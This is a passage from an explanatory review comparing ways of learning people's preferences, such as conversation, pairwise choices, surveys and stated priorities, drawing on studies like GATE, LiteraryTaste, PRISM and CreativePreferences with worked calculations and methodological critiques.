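One argument for talking is that a sentence can convey more than a choice can. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a study of robots that learn what people want, notes that a choice between two options contains at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Someone who judges a pair every 15 seconds therefore conveys at most 20 bits in five minutes, while the sentence "I never read about finance" rules out a whole class of articles at once. In the robot study, comments comparing two movements led to better results in less time than choices did, and most users preferred giving comments.

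Twenty bits is more than it may seem. It is enough to pick out one taste from about a million (2²⁰), provided that each pair splits the remaining possibilities evenly and the person never makes a mistake. In practice, pairs tell the listener less than this. If the probability of one answer is p, the information that the listener can expect from hearing the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

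This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.47 bits when the listener was already 90% sure of the answer. If a reader departs from her usual pick 8% of the time, that noise removes H(0.08), or 0.40 bits, per pair, so 20 pairs give at most 12 bits.

A sentence can easily match that. Suppose a news site covers 40 topics and a reader reads about exactly three of them, with every set of three equally likely. There are 9,880 such sets, so naming her topics conveys log₂ 9,880, or about 13 bits. She would need at least 14 perfect choices to convey as much.

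Her sentence is useful because the listener can recognise an article about tennis. "I like paragraphs that flow" is much less useful. If 80% of readers would say the same, it conveys log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, and the listener can't use even that without knowing which paragraphs flow. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of how developers train AI systems on human judgements, describes the same difficulty. People can convey a lot in one comment, but imprecise speech and cultural differences make comments hard to build into a reward model.

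A shortage of bits probably wasn't what limited the labels in GATE. Across the three tasks, people's answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as if 77% of people gave the same answer. At that rate, a person's answers about all 16 articles contain at most about 12 bits, which 20 well-chosen labels could in principle convey. But a "no" to an article on share prices might mean that the person dislikes finance, the newspaper or that headline, and saying "I never read about finance" would make the reason clear.

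### The same five minutes spent on pairs

Several of the GATE researchers helped to run a trial in which choosing got better tools. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer open questions or to choose between pairs, and used both to predict which news articles they would prefer. Their own method for choosing pairs, called OPEN, works like this:

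1. GPT-4 lists ten features of articles that may matter to people, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. A program generates many guesses about how much the person cares about each feature.
3. It looks for the pair of options whose answer should narrow down those guesses the most. Each option has two of the ten features.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
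5. The person picks one. Using the Bradley–Terry model, the program gives more weight to the guesses that made this pick likely, then returns to step 3.

If she would choose science and sport over politics and food according to half of the guesses, and the reverse according to the other half, her answer rules out half of the guesses. The program would learn nothing from a pair on which all the guesses agree.

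About 40 people used each combination of questions and predictor. They then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 new pairs, seeing only the headlines and opening lines. The score again rewarded early gains.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairs, including the pairs that OPEN had selected. But when the Bradley–Terry model made the predictions from OPEN's pairs, choosing did best of all, so GPT-4 had failed to use some of the information in the same picks. This casts doubt on GATE's comparison with labelled articles. Open questions still did best in that comparison when Li and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o, but they used only language models to make the predictions.

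The trial doesn't show that choosing is better in general. The Bradley–Terry model couldn't use the answers to open questions, so the conditions differed in both the questions and the predictor. The test also consisted of pairs, which may have favoured a method that learned from pairs. Some participants also found the open questions poor. One complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept repeating a question.

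OPEN's pairs also involved a good deal of language. GPT-4 named all ten features before the person made any choices, so OPEN could not learn about anything GPT-4 had left out, such as how much a reader cared about the rhythm of the opening sentence. People also did much worse when they had to interpret the lists of features themselves, without GPT-4's questions and examples.

Both trials relied on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models might ask better questions and make better use of 20 picks. No trial from 2025 or 2026 is known to give conversation and pairwise choice equal time, but there may be one.

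Much of the later work on GATE has tried to train models to ask better questions. Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods, but they tested their system on simulated users. A language model answered questions as a person with a written profile, and GPT-4 judged the results. Such a simulated user has few preferences that words can't convey, so the test can't show how well questioning works for tacit taste. When Li and colleagues tried simulated users, the methods that did well with them also tended to do well with people on the tasks about articles and emails, but not on the one about stealing bread.

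### Weights that people state and weights that researchers infer

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. Predictions from these rankings were much less accurate than those from the weights OPEN had learned. This seems to conflict with the home-rental studies, in which people's reported weights came close to the fitted ones.

Part of the difference may come from asking for a ranking. Someone who ranks science first and politics second might care about science slightly more or ten times more. When Handa and colleagues reduced OPEN's own weights to a ranking, its predictions got worse too. In the home-rental studies, participants gave ratings instead of a ranking, so they could express more of what they knew.

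Market researchers have compared stated and inferred weights for decades. In conjoint analysis, people rate whole products or choose between them. The products differ in several attributes, such as laptops with different prices, screens and battery lives. Researchers then use a statistical model to infer how much each attribute matters. In the self-explicated approach, people say how much they like each version of an attribute and how important the attribute is.

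Srinivasan and Park (1997), in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, studied business students' preferences among jobs. They first asked students how much each job attribute mattered to them, then added a conjoint analysis, based on choices, of the attributes each student weighted most heavily. The stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

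Most people discuss attributes such as salary and location before choosing a job, much as they discuss the attributes of a home before renting it, so stated weights are likely to do well here. As with the table of homes, neither stated weights nor choices can reveal an attribute that the researcher's list leaves out.

### Adding an interview to hundreds of ratings

Preferences about photographs are harder to put into words than preferences about news topics. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and then answer 35 questions in a chat with a language model. The questions covered what they liked to see in pictures, which images moved them, and their general likes and dislikes. The researchers held out the ratings of 45 photographs for the test. Because the interview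 came after the ratings, it could hardly have changed them.

A language model used the interview and the other 255 ratings to suggest features, described in words, that might explain what each person liked. Another model scored how well each feature fitted each photograph. A program then learned from the person's ratings how to combine these scores. In some versions, it also used the predictions of an image network trained on the same ratings. The version that did best had the following average errors.

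| What the prediction used | Without the interview | With the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | 0.561 | – |
| Features in words alone | 0.616 | 0.619 |
| Features in words and the image network | 0.552 | 0.549 |

Abe and colleagues concluded that the interview played a crucial role, because only the full system with the interview was reliably better than the image network. But the interview reduced the error by just 0.003 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten versions of the system they tried, the interview improved only this one, made no difference in another, and made the other eight slightly worse.

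The study therefore offers little evidence that talking adds anything when the listener already has 255 ratings. It leaves open whether an interview helps when the listener has only ten ratings, or none. Even a long interview doesn't always help. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that a model predicted 46 people's answers to moral and practical dilemmas no better with an hour-long interview than without one.

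The features described in words did worse on their own than the image network, so they missed something about people's taste in photographs. But a language model wrote most of those features, and the people themselves might have supplied better ones.

People in this study made larger errors than any program when predicting others' ratings. Each participant saw the 255 ratings of five others, along with a summary of their interviews, and tried to predict the remaining 45. The participants' predictions tended to lean towards their own taste. An interviewer who loves misty lakes, for example, may assume that someone who says "I like quiet pictures" loves them too.

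The system also came closer to people's original ratings than they did when they rated the photographs again over two weeks later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste better than her future self can. But second ratings are noisy, as repeated picks are, so a program that has learned from hundreds of ratings can come closer to the originals even if her taste has not changed.

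### Turning choices into words that people can edit

Talking and choosing can also work together. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports that people using a recommendation system preferred questions about attributes early in a conversation and example items later, once their wishes had become more concrete. The order users prefer may not give the best predictions.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, begin with a person's choices, put what a model infers from them into words, and let the person correct it. Their experiment on films worked like this:

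1. A language model suggested reasons for choosing one film over another, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth, humour and action.
2. It compared films on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into scores. The researchers used the scores to locate each dimension in a numerical representation of the films.
3. The participant chose between two films 20 times. After each choice, the program displayed three statements about what it suggested, for instance that she loved humour or wasn't into action.
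4. Some participants could keep or remove each statement, while others could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".
5. The program looked for weights that explained the choices without straying far from the corrections.

In the last step, the program minimises

−Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

θ is the set of weights the program estimates, and θ̄ is the set that the person's corrections imply. The first term is small when the weights make her choices likely. The second penalises extreme weights, and the third penalises weights that differ from θ̄. If μ is 0, the corrections have no effect, and a larger μ gives them more influence relative to her choices.

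Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their experiment and ran it with 449 people on films and 450 on moral dilemmas. The table gives the changes in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points.

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones, with no corrections | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 (not reliable) |
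| Adding corrections on the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came from the named dimensions, before anyone had corrected anything. Two films can differ in thousands of ways, and twenty choices are too few to learn which differences mattered. It helps to start with information from the language model that emotional depth is more likely to matter than an arbitrary mixture of features. A person's choices can therefore be easier to interpret with a vocabulary she didn't supply.

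Corrections helped most when the program had only a few choices to work from, and helped less as the number of choices grew. Making corrections also took extra time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a participant would have done better to spend that time making more choices.

In the film experiment, people who could keep or remove statements in a summary of their taste clearly preferred the version that used their corrections, although it predicted no more accurately than the version that ignored them. Feeling that a description fits is weak evidence that it does, as it was when people gave reasons for choosing faces they had not chosen. An investigator should therefore test such a summary on new choices, even if the person strongly approves of it.

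The model received the films as text, including the title, genres, director, cast and a short plot summary. It could have picked up a preference for a certain style of camera work only indirectly, for example through the director's name. The method can therefore correct the weight of an attribute the model has already named, but it gives a person no direct way to add a missing one.

A person may also name an attribute the listener doesn't know how to measure, as the reader does when she says "flow". In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such attributes soft. They define softness as the range of reasonable interpretations a description allows. An essay's "originality", for instance, could lie in its ideas, style or structure. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions were softer and gave the softer ones a wider range of interpretations.

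The AttriFy system estimates how soft a description is and asks the user questions when it seems too vague. It then writes a short program that calculates the attribute for every text in a collection. The user can inspect the results and accept, reject or change the interpretation.

For the reader, such a system might first measure flow by average sentence length and show her the highest-scoring paragraphs. If she objected that several were dull, it might instead count how often a sentence begins with something mentioned in the previous sentence. She could reject each definition by looking at examples, without having to say what she meant by flow. Holter and colleagues deal only with defining attributes and leave it to other methods to learn how much a person cares about them. An investigator would still need to test whether the final definition captured her taste by checking how well it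 predicted her choices between new paragraphs.

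## Stated priorities matched with the same people's choices

The trials that compared talking with choosing gave each person about five minutes. Other researchers have built larger datasets, in which people fill in a survey about what matters to them and then judge real texts. A survey is a limited form of talking, because nobody follows up a vague answer. But researchers can compare each person's answers with dozens of that person's judgements, and anyone can later test new predictors on the same data.

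### Sixty readers and 100 pairs of passages

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied 60 readers recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers. The readers first answered survey questions about how often they read, why they read and which genres they enjoyed, and rated the importance of twelve qualities of a text, such as original style, rich characters and a gripping plot. Each reader then saw 100 pairs of passages, each passage about 150 words long, and chose one from each pair. The passages came from old and modern novels, poems, an online writing forum and a writers' workshop, and language models wrote some of them. The survey came first so that the passages would not influence how readers described their taste.

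Three readers judged each pair, and their average agreement was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both passages in a pair are equally likely to win, this means two readers choose the same one about 57% of the time. The readers' survey answers about textual qualities differed almost as much, so the survey did not fail simply because everyone gave the same answers.

Chung and colleagues trained predictors on 90 of a reader's choices and tested them on the other ten, repeating this until they had tested every choice. The best predictor was a small language model that they trained further on one reader's choices. It correctly predicted 75.8% of that reader's held-out choices, and about 70% even when they trained it on only 15.

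| What the predictor knew about the reader | Predictor | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 90 choices | Language model trained on them | 75.8% |
| 90 choices | Neural network | 71% |
| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62% |
| A written profile based on 90 choices | OpenAI's o4-mini | 61.4% |
| Five choices picked at random | o4-mini | 56.5% |
| The same kind of choices, plus the survey | o4-mini | 59.2% |
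| The survey alone | o4-mini | 61.4% |
| The survey, after training on many readers' choices | Weights adjusted to the survey answers | 62.4% |

The last predictor in the table starts with the same weights for everyone and adjusts them using each reader's survey answers. It was about as accurate (63.4%) for readers whose choices it had never seen. All the predictors that used the survey also used demographic details, such as education.

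Survey answers helped o4-mini when it had five choices to work from. But it did better with the survey answers alone, perhaps because a sample of only five choices was misleading.

What the readers said about themselves may have contributed little even to the 61.4%. Without any information about the readers, o4-mini predicted which passage the majority of three readers preferred about 68% of the time. Given the low agreement here, one reader sides with the majority of the three about 79% of the time. A predictor that matches the majority 68% of the time will therefore match a single reader about 60% of the time (0.68 × 0.79 + 0.32 × 0.21), or slightly more if it is most accurate on the pairs on which readers agree most. So o4-mini might have come close to 61.4% by predicting the same choices for everyone.

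### Why 75.8% is probably too high

Chung and colleagues trained the language model for ten passes over each set of choices. After each pass they tested it on the held-out pairs, and they kept the version with the best test accuracy, so the held-out choices helped to select the predictor.

With just ten test pairs, choosing the best pass could raise the score a great deal. A predictor that guessed at random on ten pairs, and guessed again after each of ten passes, would average 74% on its best pass. A real model would gain less from this selection because it changes only gradually between passes. The gain would also be smaller if the researchers picked one pass for all the readers instead of picking separately each time. The published figures don't show how much of the 75.8%, or of the 70% from 15 choices, comes from this selection.

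The neural network in the table had the same advantage. Logistic regression did not, and its 62% from 90 choices was no better than the best result with the survey. Chung and colleagues think that the more complex models did better because what a reader values changes with the passage, which a fixed set of weights can't capture. If so, these would be the hardest preferences to describe. But selecting the best pass could produce the same pattern. The data are public, so someone could test this by choosing the number of passes on a separate set of pairs.

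The study therefore shows more clearly that this survey predicted poorly than that choices predicted well. It doesn't report how often readers would have made the same choices again, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

### What the survey did not ask

Chung and colleagues suggest three reasons why the survey performed poorly. The survey may have left out what mattered, 60 readers may have been too few for a model to learn how statements relate to choices, or readers' statements may have been unhelpful or wrong.

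There is some evidence for the first. The researchers had a language model identify 13 qualities in the passages, such as suspense, vivid imagery and the use of dialogue to reveal character, then estimated how much each reader's choices depended on them. One reader preferred dialogue far more strongly than anyone else, but the survey had no question about dialogue. An open question might well have revealed that preference.

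Other answers did fit the choices. All nine readers in a group that tended to choose suspenseful passages had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thriller novels. However, the researchers picked out such matches afterwards from a long list of answers, and crime novels are popular with readers in general.

Knowing that a reader is an expert, such as a critic, may also help predict which stories they will like, even if they can't explain their preferences. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) estimated what 101 readers valued from their judgements of 1,471 stories, rather than by asking them. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mainly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story developed its themes and to its emotional course.

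### What people say they want from an AI system

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a much larger collection about responses from AI systems, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI system's responses were, for example, factual and informative, safe, creative, or in keeping with their values. They also wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave.

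Most participants then held about six conversations. They opened each with a question or remark of their own, and up to four language models replied. Participants rated every reply from 1 to 100 and continued with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards they rated the best opening reply on seven of the survey's attributes, rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and commented on the conversation in their own words.

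*PEARL* (2026), a paper on AI systems that adapt to changing preferences, describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines a survey of people's preferences with their ratings of several replies to the same prompt. Much of what researchers know about how stated preferences relate to ratings therefore depends on PRISM's participants and models.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the survey answers of 1,396 of these people with their ratings of 29,347 opening replies from 21 models. They measured twelve features of each reply. Seven were meant to match survey attributes, and the other five, including length, were not in the survey.

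They estimated the weight of each feature with this model:

rating = c + Σ β_k x_k + m + p + error

Here c is a separate constant for each conversation, which limits the comparison to replies that the same person rated for the same prompt. The variable x_k is how many standard deviations a reply is above the others on feature k, and β_k is the weight of that feature in rating points. The terms m and p adjust for which model wrote the reply and where the reply appeared on the screen.

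Length had the largest weight. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69, and lists and headings added 1.93. Phrases refusing to answer or mentioning that the model was an AI lowered the score by 2.14 points. Cautious phrases, meant to indicate safety, made almost no difference, although participants had rated safety as very important in the survey.

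These figures describe associations, and longer replies may differ from shorter ones in ways the researchers did not measure. When participants later compared two replies from the same model, the weight of length was 1.84. PRISM also instructed the models to keep their replies under 50 words, so participants who preferred the longer of two replies might not have wanted one of 500 words. Whether a liking for length is a taste or a bias in judgement is a separate question.

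### Three ways to measure an attribute

To test whether people reward what they say matters, Chen and colleagues scored attributes such as "factual and informative" in three ways. A text proxy was a single feature of the reply. A lens composite, named after the lens model of judgement, combined all twelve features according to how well they predicted participants' impressions of the attribute. A model profile was based on other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the reply, rather than on the reply itself.

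They also adjusted the survey answers, because people rated nearly everything as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89. For each person, they calculated how far an attribute stood above or below that person's average, in standard deviations. If P_k is this relative priority, the person's weight for attribute k is

β_k + γ_k P_k

β_k is the weight for someone who gives the attribute average priority, and γ_k shows how much the weight rises with priority. If γ_k is 0, people who say that an attribute matters especially to them reward it no more than anyone else does. The table gives the average of γ_k over the seven attributes when all three measures were in the same analysis.

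| Measure | How it scores a reply for "factual and informative" | Match with stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict impressions of factuality | 0.33 |
| Model profile | How factual other participants found the model's replies | 0.85 |

So the same survey answers seem unrelated to people's ratings on one measure and clearly related on another. The text proxies poorly captured what people noticed. Replies with more numbers and names did not seem more factual to participants, and replies with cautious phrases did not seem safer. Longer replies, however, did seem more factual and informative. Someone who says she wants informative answers may therefore reward length because a longer answer makes her feel informed, in which case she, like the reader who says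 "flow", has named an attribute but not the cue she judges it by.

Model profiles might have matched people's priorities only because some models were better at everything. The seven profiles were closely correlated across the models, averaging 0.92. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as safety with creativity. The average match fell from 0.93 (when they analysed the profiles on their own) to −0.06. Some of the original match, 0.29, also remained after they removed the models' general quality. So people who especially valued safety, for example, tended to favour models that others found safe in particular.

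The rise from 0.00 to 0.85 doesn't prove that stated priorities match better the closer a measure is to people's impressions. The profiles average many people's impressions and are fairly reliable, while the lens composites predicted new impressions poorly. The middle figure is also too uncertain to distinguish from either of the others once the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. Only the difference between the text proxies and the profiles is well established, and it comes from an analysis they added after writing their plan. Their planned test used only the text proxies and found no reliable average match.

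Even the best match is small. Suppose one participant's priority for factuality is one standard deviation above her average, and another's is one below. If model A's profile for factuality is one standard deviation higher than model B's, a match of 0.85 means the first participant favours model A by 1.7 points more than the second does. By comparison, the gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings in the same conversation was typically 52 points.

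People's reasons for particular choices followed the same pattern. When participants said they had chosen a reply because it was factual, they usually rated it as factual too, but their reasons had little connection with any feature the researchers measured. They rated their reasons and the reply together at the end of the conversation, so they may have made one fit the other. They also gave similar reasons from one conversation to the next. As with the women choosing posters, the reasons carried some information but were not independent evidence of what had caused the choice.

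### Asking for a shorter answer

Participants' comments after each conversation were more concrete than the survey. They were typically about 25 words long and included remarks such as "too long" or "needs more detail". Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to identify these remarks, and found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%.

Each participant's score was the share of their conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. A test of whether this score predicted the weight of length in a different conversation gave a coefficient of −6.16. For example, someone who asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations, and never for a longer one, has a score of 0.2. Their weight of length would be about 1.2 points lower than that of someone who made no such request, or roughly 4.3 instead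 of 5.6. Someone who asked for shorter answers in every conversation would be almost indifferent to length.

The result held when the researchers used only comments from conversations before the ratings in question. The coefficient was −3.50, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. Participants' remarks about one set of answers therefore helped predict how they would judge the next.

When Chen and colleagues analyzed the requests together with all seven relative priorities from the survey, the requests predicted how much weight people gave to length as well as before, and the priorities did not detectably improve the prediction. The original slider ratings, which were not adjusted for each person's average, did improve it. People who thought it important for a system to reflect their values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected.

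It is harder to explain why requests about length did not predict how much length affected people's ratings in the conversation that prompted the requests. People may be most likely to complain about length when they otherwise like a long answer best, so they rate it highly despite the complaint. The researchers did not test this explanation.

An independent reader checked a sample of comments and found that the rules for detecting requests also missed about four in five of them, often indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. About three-quarters of the comments the rules flagged were real requests. Such errors usually make an association look weaker than it is, but Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

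An abstract questionnaire can miss a preference that someone readily expresses about an example. An interviewer who asks "How important is it that answers are informative?" may never learn that the person finds most answers too long. If he shows her one and asks what she would change, she may say so at once. Because she can put the preference into words when given an example, her not mentioning it in reply to the abstract question doesn't show that it is tacit.

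But the survey and the comments differed in subject as well as form. The survey never mentioned length, and a slider labelled "I prefer short answers" might have worked just as well as the comments. Participants also took the survey before seeing any examples, but made their comments afterwards. A fair test would ask some people an abstract question about length, ask others to comment on the length of an example, and compare how well the two kinds of answer predict people's later choices. Researchers could also check the sentences that PRISM participants wrote before their first conversation, to see whether people mention length before they have seen an example.

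### How little personal information helped

People's requests about length predicted how they weighted length, but barely helped predict which reply they would prefer. Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model, which learned from other people's ratings and used no information about the person, and then added different kinds of personal information. The pooled model alone put 65.8% of held-out pairs of replies in the right order.

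| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, combined with model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Similarity of the reply to the person's written wishes | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's own weights for features, from other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
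| The person's liking for particular models, from other ratings | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Age, sex and other background details | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with nothing personal added | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, compared with one in 90 for the more flexible pooled model. The gain from comments is the only gain from personal information whose interval lies above zero, and with so many comparisons it could be due to chance. The rules detected no request about length from most participants, so this information could make little difference for them.

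A person's past ratings did no better than their comments, even though people wanted different things. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people (on a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings vary). If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal replies.

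Those people were difficult to identify. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights from each half. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlation was just as low in simulations with realistic differences between people, because six conversations contain too little information to estimate a person's weights.

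*EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individuals, reports that PRISM participants made about 19.5 comparisons on average, and some made only about ten. The readers in LiteraryTaste made 100. Their tastes also had little in common, which left more for a personal model to learn. Either difference could explain why personal choices seemed to help so much more in LiteraryTaste, but so could the inflated test scores. If 15 choices were enough to predict a reader's taste with 70% accuracy, PRISM's histories should not have been far too short, though ratings of short factual replies may reveal less about someone than choices between stories.

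Chen and colleagues' study is a working paper, and most of its findings on comments, individual differences and prediction are exploratory. They wrote down their main tests before running them but did not register the plan publicly. The models in PRISM date from 2023, and people may weigh length, refusals and formatting differently in the longer answers that current systems give.

### The same people two years later

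Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer AI systems that have learned from their own ratings. In September 2025 they invited 530 of the PRISM participants back. Each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which:

1. a generic version
2. a pooled version, which the researchers had trained on all PRISM participants' ratings
3. a personalised version, which had also learned a numerical code for each participant from that person's ratings
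4. a prompted version, which received a written description of the participant

For half of the participants, the written description gave only background details such as age and employment. For the rest, another language model had added a summary of what they said they wanted and which replies they had preferred in 2023.

| Version | Share of opening replies that participants preferred | Average rating compared with the generic version, after the conversation |
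|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The pooled version had about three-quarters of the personalised version's advantage over the generic one. Learning from the individual added only 1.46 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled version may already adapt to people through their questions. If people who ask for practical advice tend to prefer one kind of answer and people who want to argue about politics tend to prefer another, a model can learn this without knowing who is asking.

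In the prompted version, half of the descriptions contained nothing that participants had said about their preferences, and the others mixed their statements with a summary of their past choices. Its poor result therefore does not show that people's statements are a worse guide to their preferences than their choices are. The prompted version also gave the shortest replies, and participants preferred longer ones. The odds that they chose a reply rose by a factor of 1.57 for each additional 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants were no longer reliably less likely to choose the prompted version than the generic one.

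Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the personalised version may have learned preferences that people can't put into words. It still had an advantage after they allowed for length, which is consistent with this. But they gave the written descriptions to small models with simple instructions, and they expect larger models to make better use of them. An interviewer might also have obtained better descriptions.

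In 2023, the participants wrote about how an AI system should behave. When the researchers showed them their statements two years later, 92% said the statements still reflected their preferences, although most now used such systems much more often. The statements are therefore unlikely to have been arbitrary, but people can hold the same view of themselves for years even if it doesn't predict their choices.

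Another part of the study comes closer to testing what a listener can learn from such statements. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background details, descriptions of their values and wishes, and the four conversations they had just held, then asked it to rank the versions as the participant would. It identified the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants were not fully consistent either, since the version they ranked first was the one they had rated highest in 69% of cases.

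GPT-4o therefore fell well short of what a good listener might achieve, though the participants' statements were not the only reason. It ranked the conversation it read first as the best in 34% of cases and the one it read last in only 15%, even though the order was random. It could also have done better than chance without using the statements, for instance by favouring longer replies. Running the same test without the statements would show whether they helped at all.

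## Large records of human verdicts set against written criteria

Six conversations per person were too few to show what individual PRISM participants preferred. Researchers who don't need to follow individuals can get far more data, because websites, journals and contests already record what people accepted, voted for or gave prizes to. Spangher and colleagues combined many of these records in a dataset called CreativePreferences, then measured how much of the pattern in the verdicts they could capture with written criteria. The dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, divided into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

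People made these judgements for their own purposes rather than for a study. In some tasks, a gatekeeper accepted or rejected every text, as a conference does with submitted papers. In others, experts picked a few winners from a large pool, or a crowd voted, cited or followed. Spangher and colleagues prefer such records partly because people being observed tend to fall back on preferences they can put into words.

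Only about 16 million of the 317 million judgements are individual decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are totals, such as the number of upvotes a story received, which don't show who voted or why.

### Three predictors

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of the verdict:

1. The programs-only predictor uses features that a computer can check by a fixed procedure, such as how a story divides into paragraphs or whether a piece of software passes its tests.
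2. The criteria predictor uses the same programs plus criteria written in words. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
3. The full model is a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and their verdicts. It also receives the criterion scores.

The programs and criteria turn each text into a list of scores, and another model learns from past verdicts how to combine those scores. So all three predictors learn from verdicts, but the first two use only each text's scores.

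By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the best possible criteria predictor can do no better than the best possible full model. If L is the verdict, X is the text and M(X) is the list of scores calculated from it, then

I(L; M(X)) ≤ I(L; X)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Calculating scores from a text can lose information about the verdict but can't add any. If two stories score the same on every criterion, a predictor that sees only the scores has to treat them alike, even if readers loved one and ignored the other. The programs' scores are in turn only part of the list that the criteria predictor uses, so programs alone can do no better than programs and criteria together.

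Real models may not follow this order, because the theorem concerns ideal predictors. A model trained on a few thousand stories may fail to learn something that a criterion covers, and the criterion scores also draw on what the language model that applies the criteria learned in its own training. Spangher and colleagues therefore give the full model the criterion scores as well as the text. They also train a version without the scores and report whichever does better, which can only raise the full model's result and widen the gap.

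### Finding criteria and estimating the missing ones

Nobody asked the voters or editors for their reasons. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to propose criteria. In one, a language model uses texts and their verdicts to suggest qualities that might explain differences in the verdicts, then suggests more based on the texts that the existing criteria misjudge. Another finds which patterns in a numerical representation of the texts go with good verdicts, then uses a language model to name them. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

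They then improved the wording of each criterion until a language model could apply it consistently. This step did not use the verdicts, so it could not fit the criteria to them. For stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for fiction written in response to prompts, the strongest criteria included "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" and a rhythm that holds when read aloud. For answers on a mathematics site, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept (an AUC of 0.55 at most). Written criteria, such as whether every step of the argument is justified, reached 0.65 to 0.66.

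Some useful criteria might still be missing. To estimate their value, the researchers adapted capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If almost every animal in today's traps already carries a mark from an earlier trapping, few unmarked animals are probably left. Here, G is how much the latest round of searching raised the AUC, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. The criteria still to be found should add at most about

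G × μ / (1 − μ)

Suppose the latest round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new. If each further round added a fifth of the gain from the round before, the missing criteria would add about 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. For a latest gain G and a share μ of new proposals, the general formula is Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + … = Gμ/(1 − μ).

This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria early. Spangher and colleagues tested this assumption by cutting their searches short at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the estimate every time. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend suggests a limit of 0.668.

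However, the estimate leaves out any quality that none of the search methods would ever propose, even if an experienced fiction editor would name it, just as a count based on trapping leaves out animals that never enter a trap. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and the researchers acknowledge that an expert's criteria might contain something theirs lack.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

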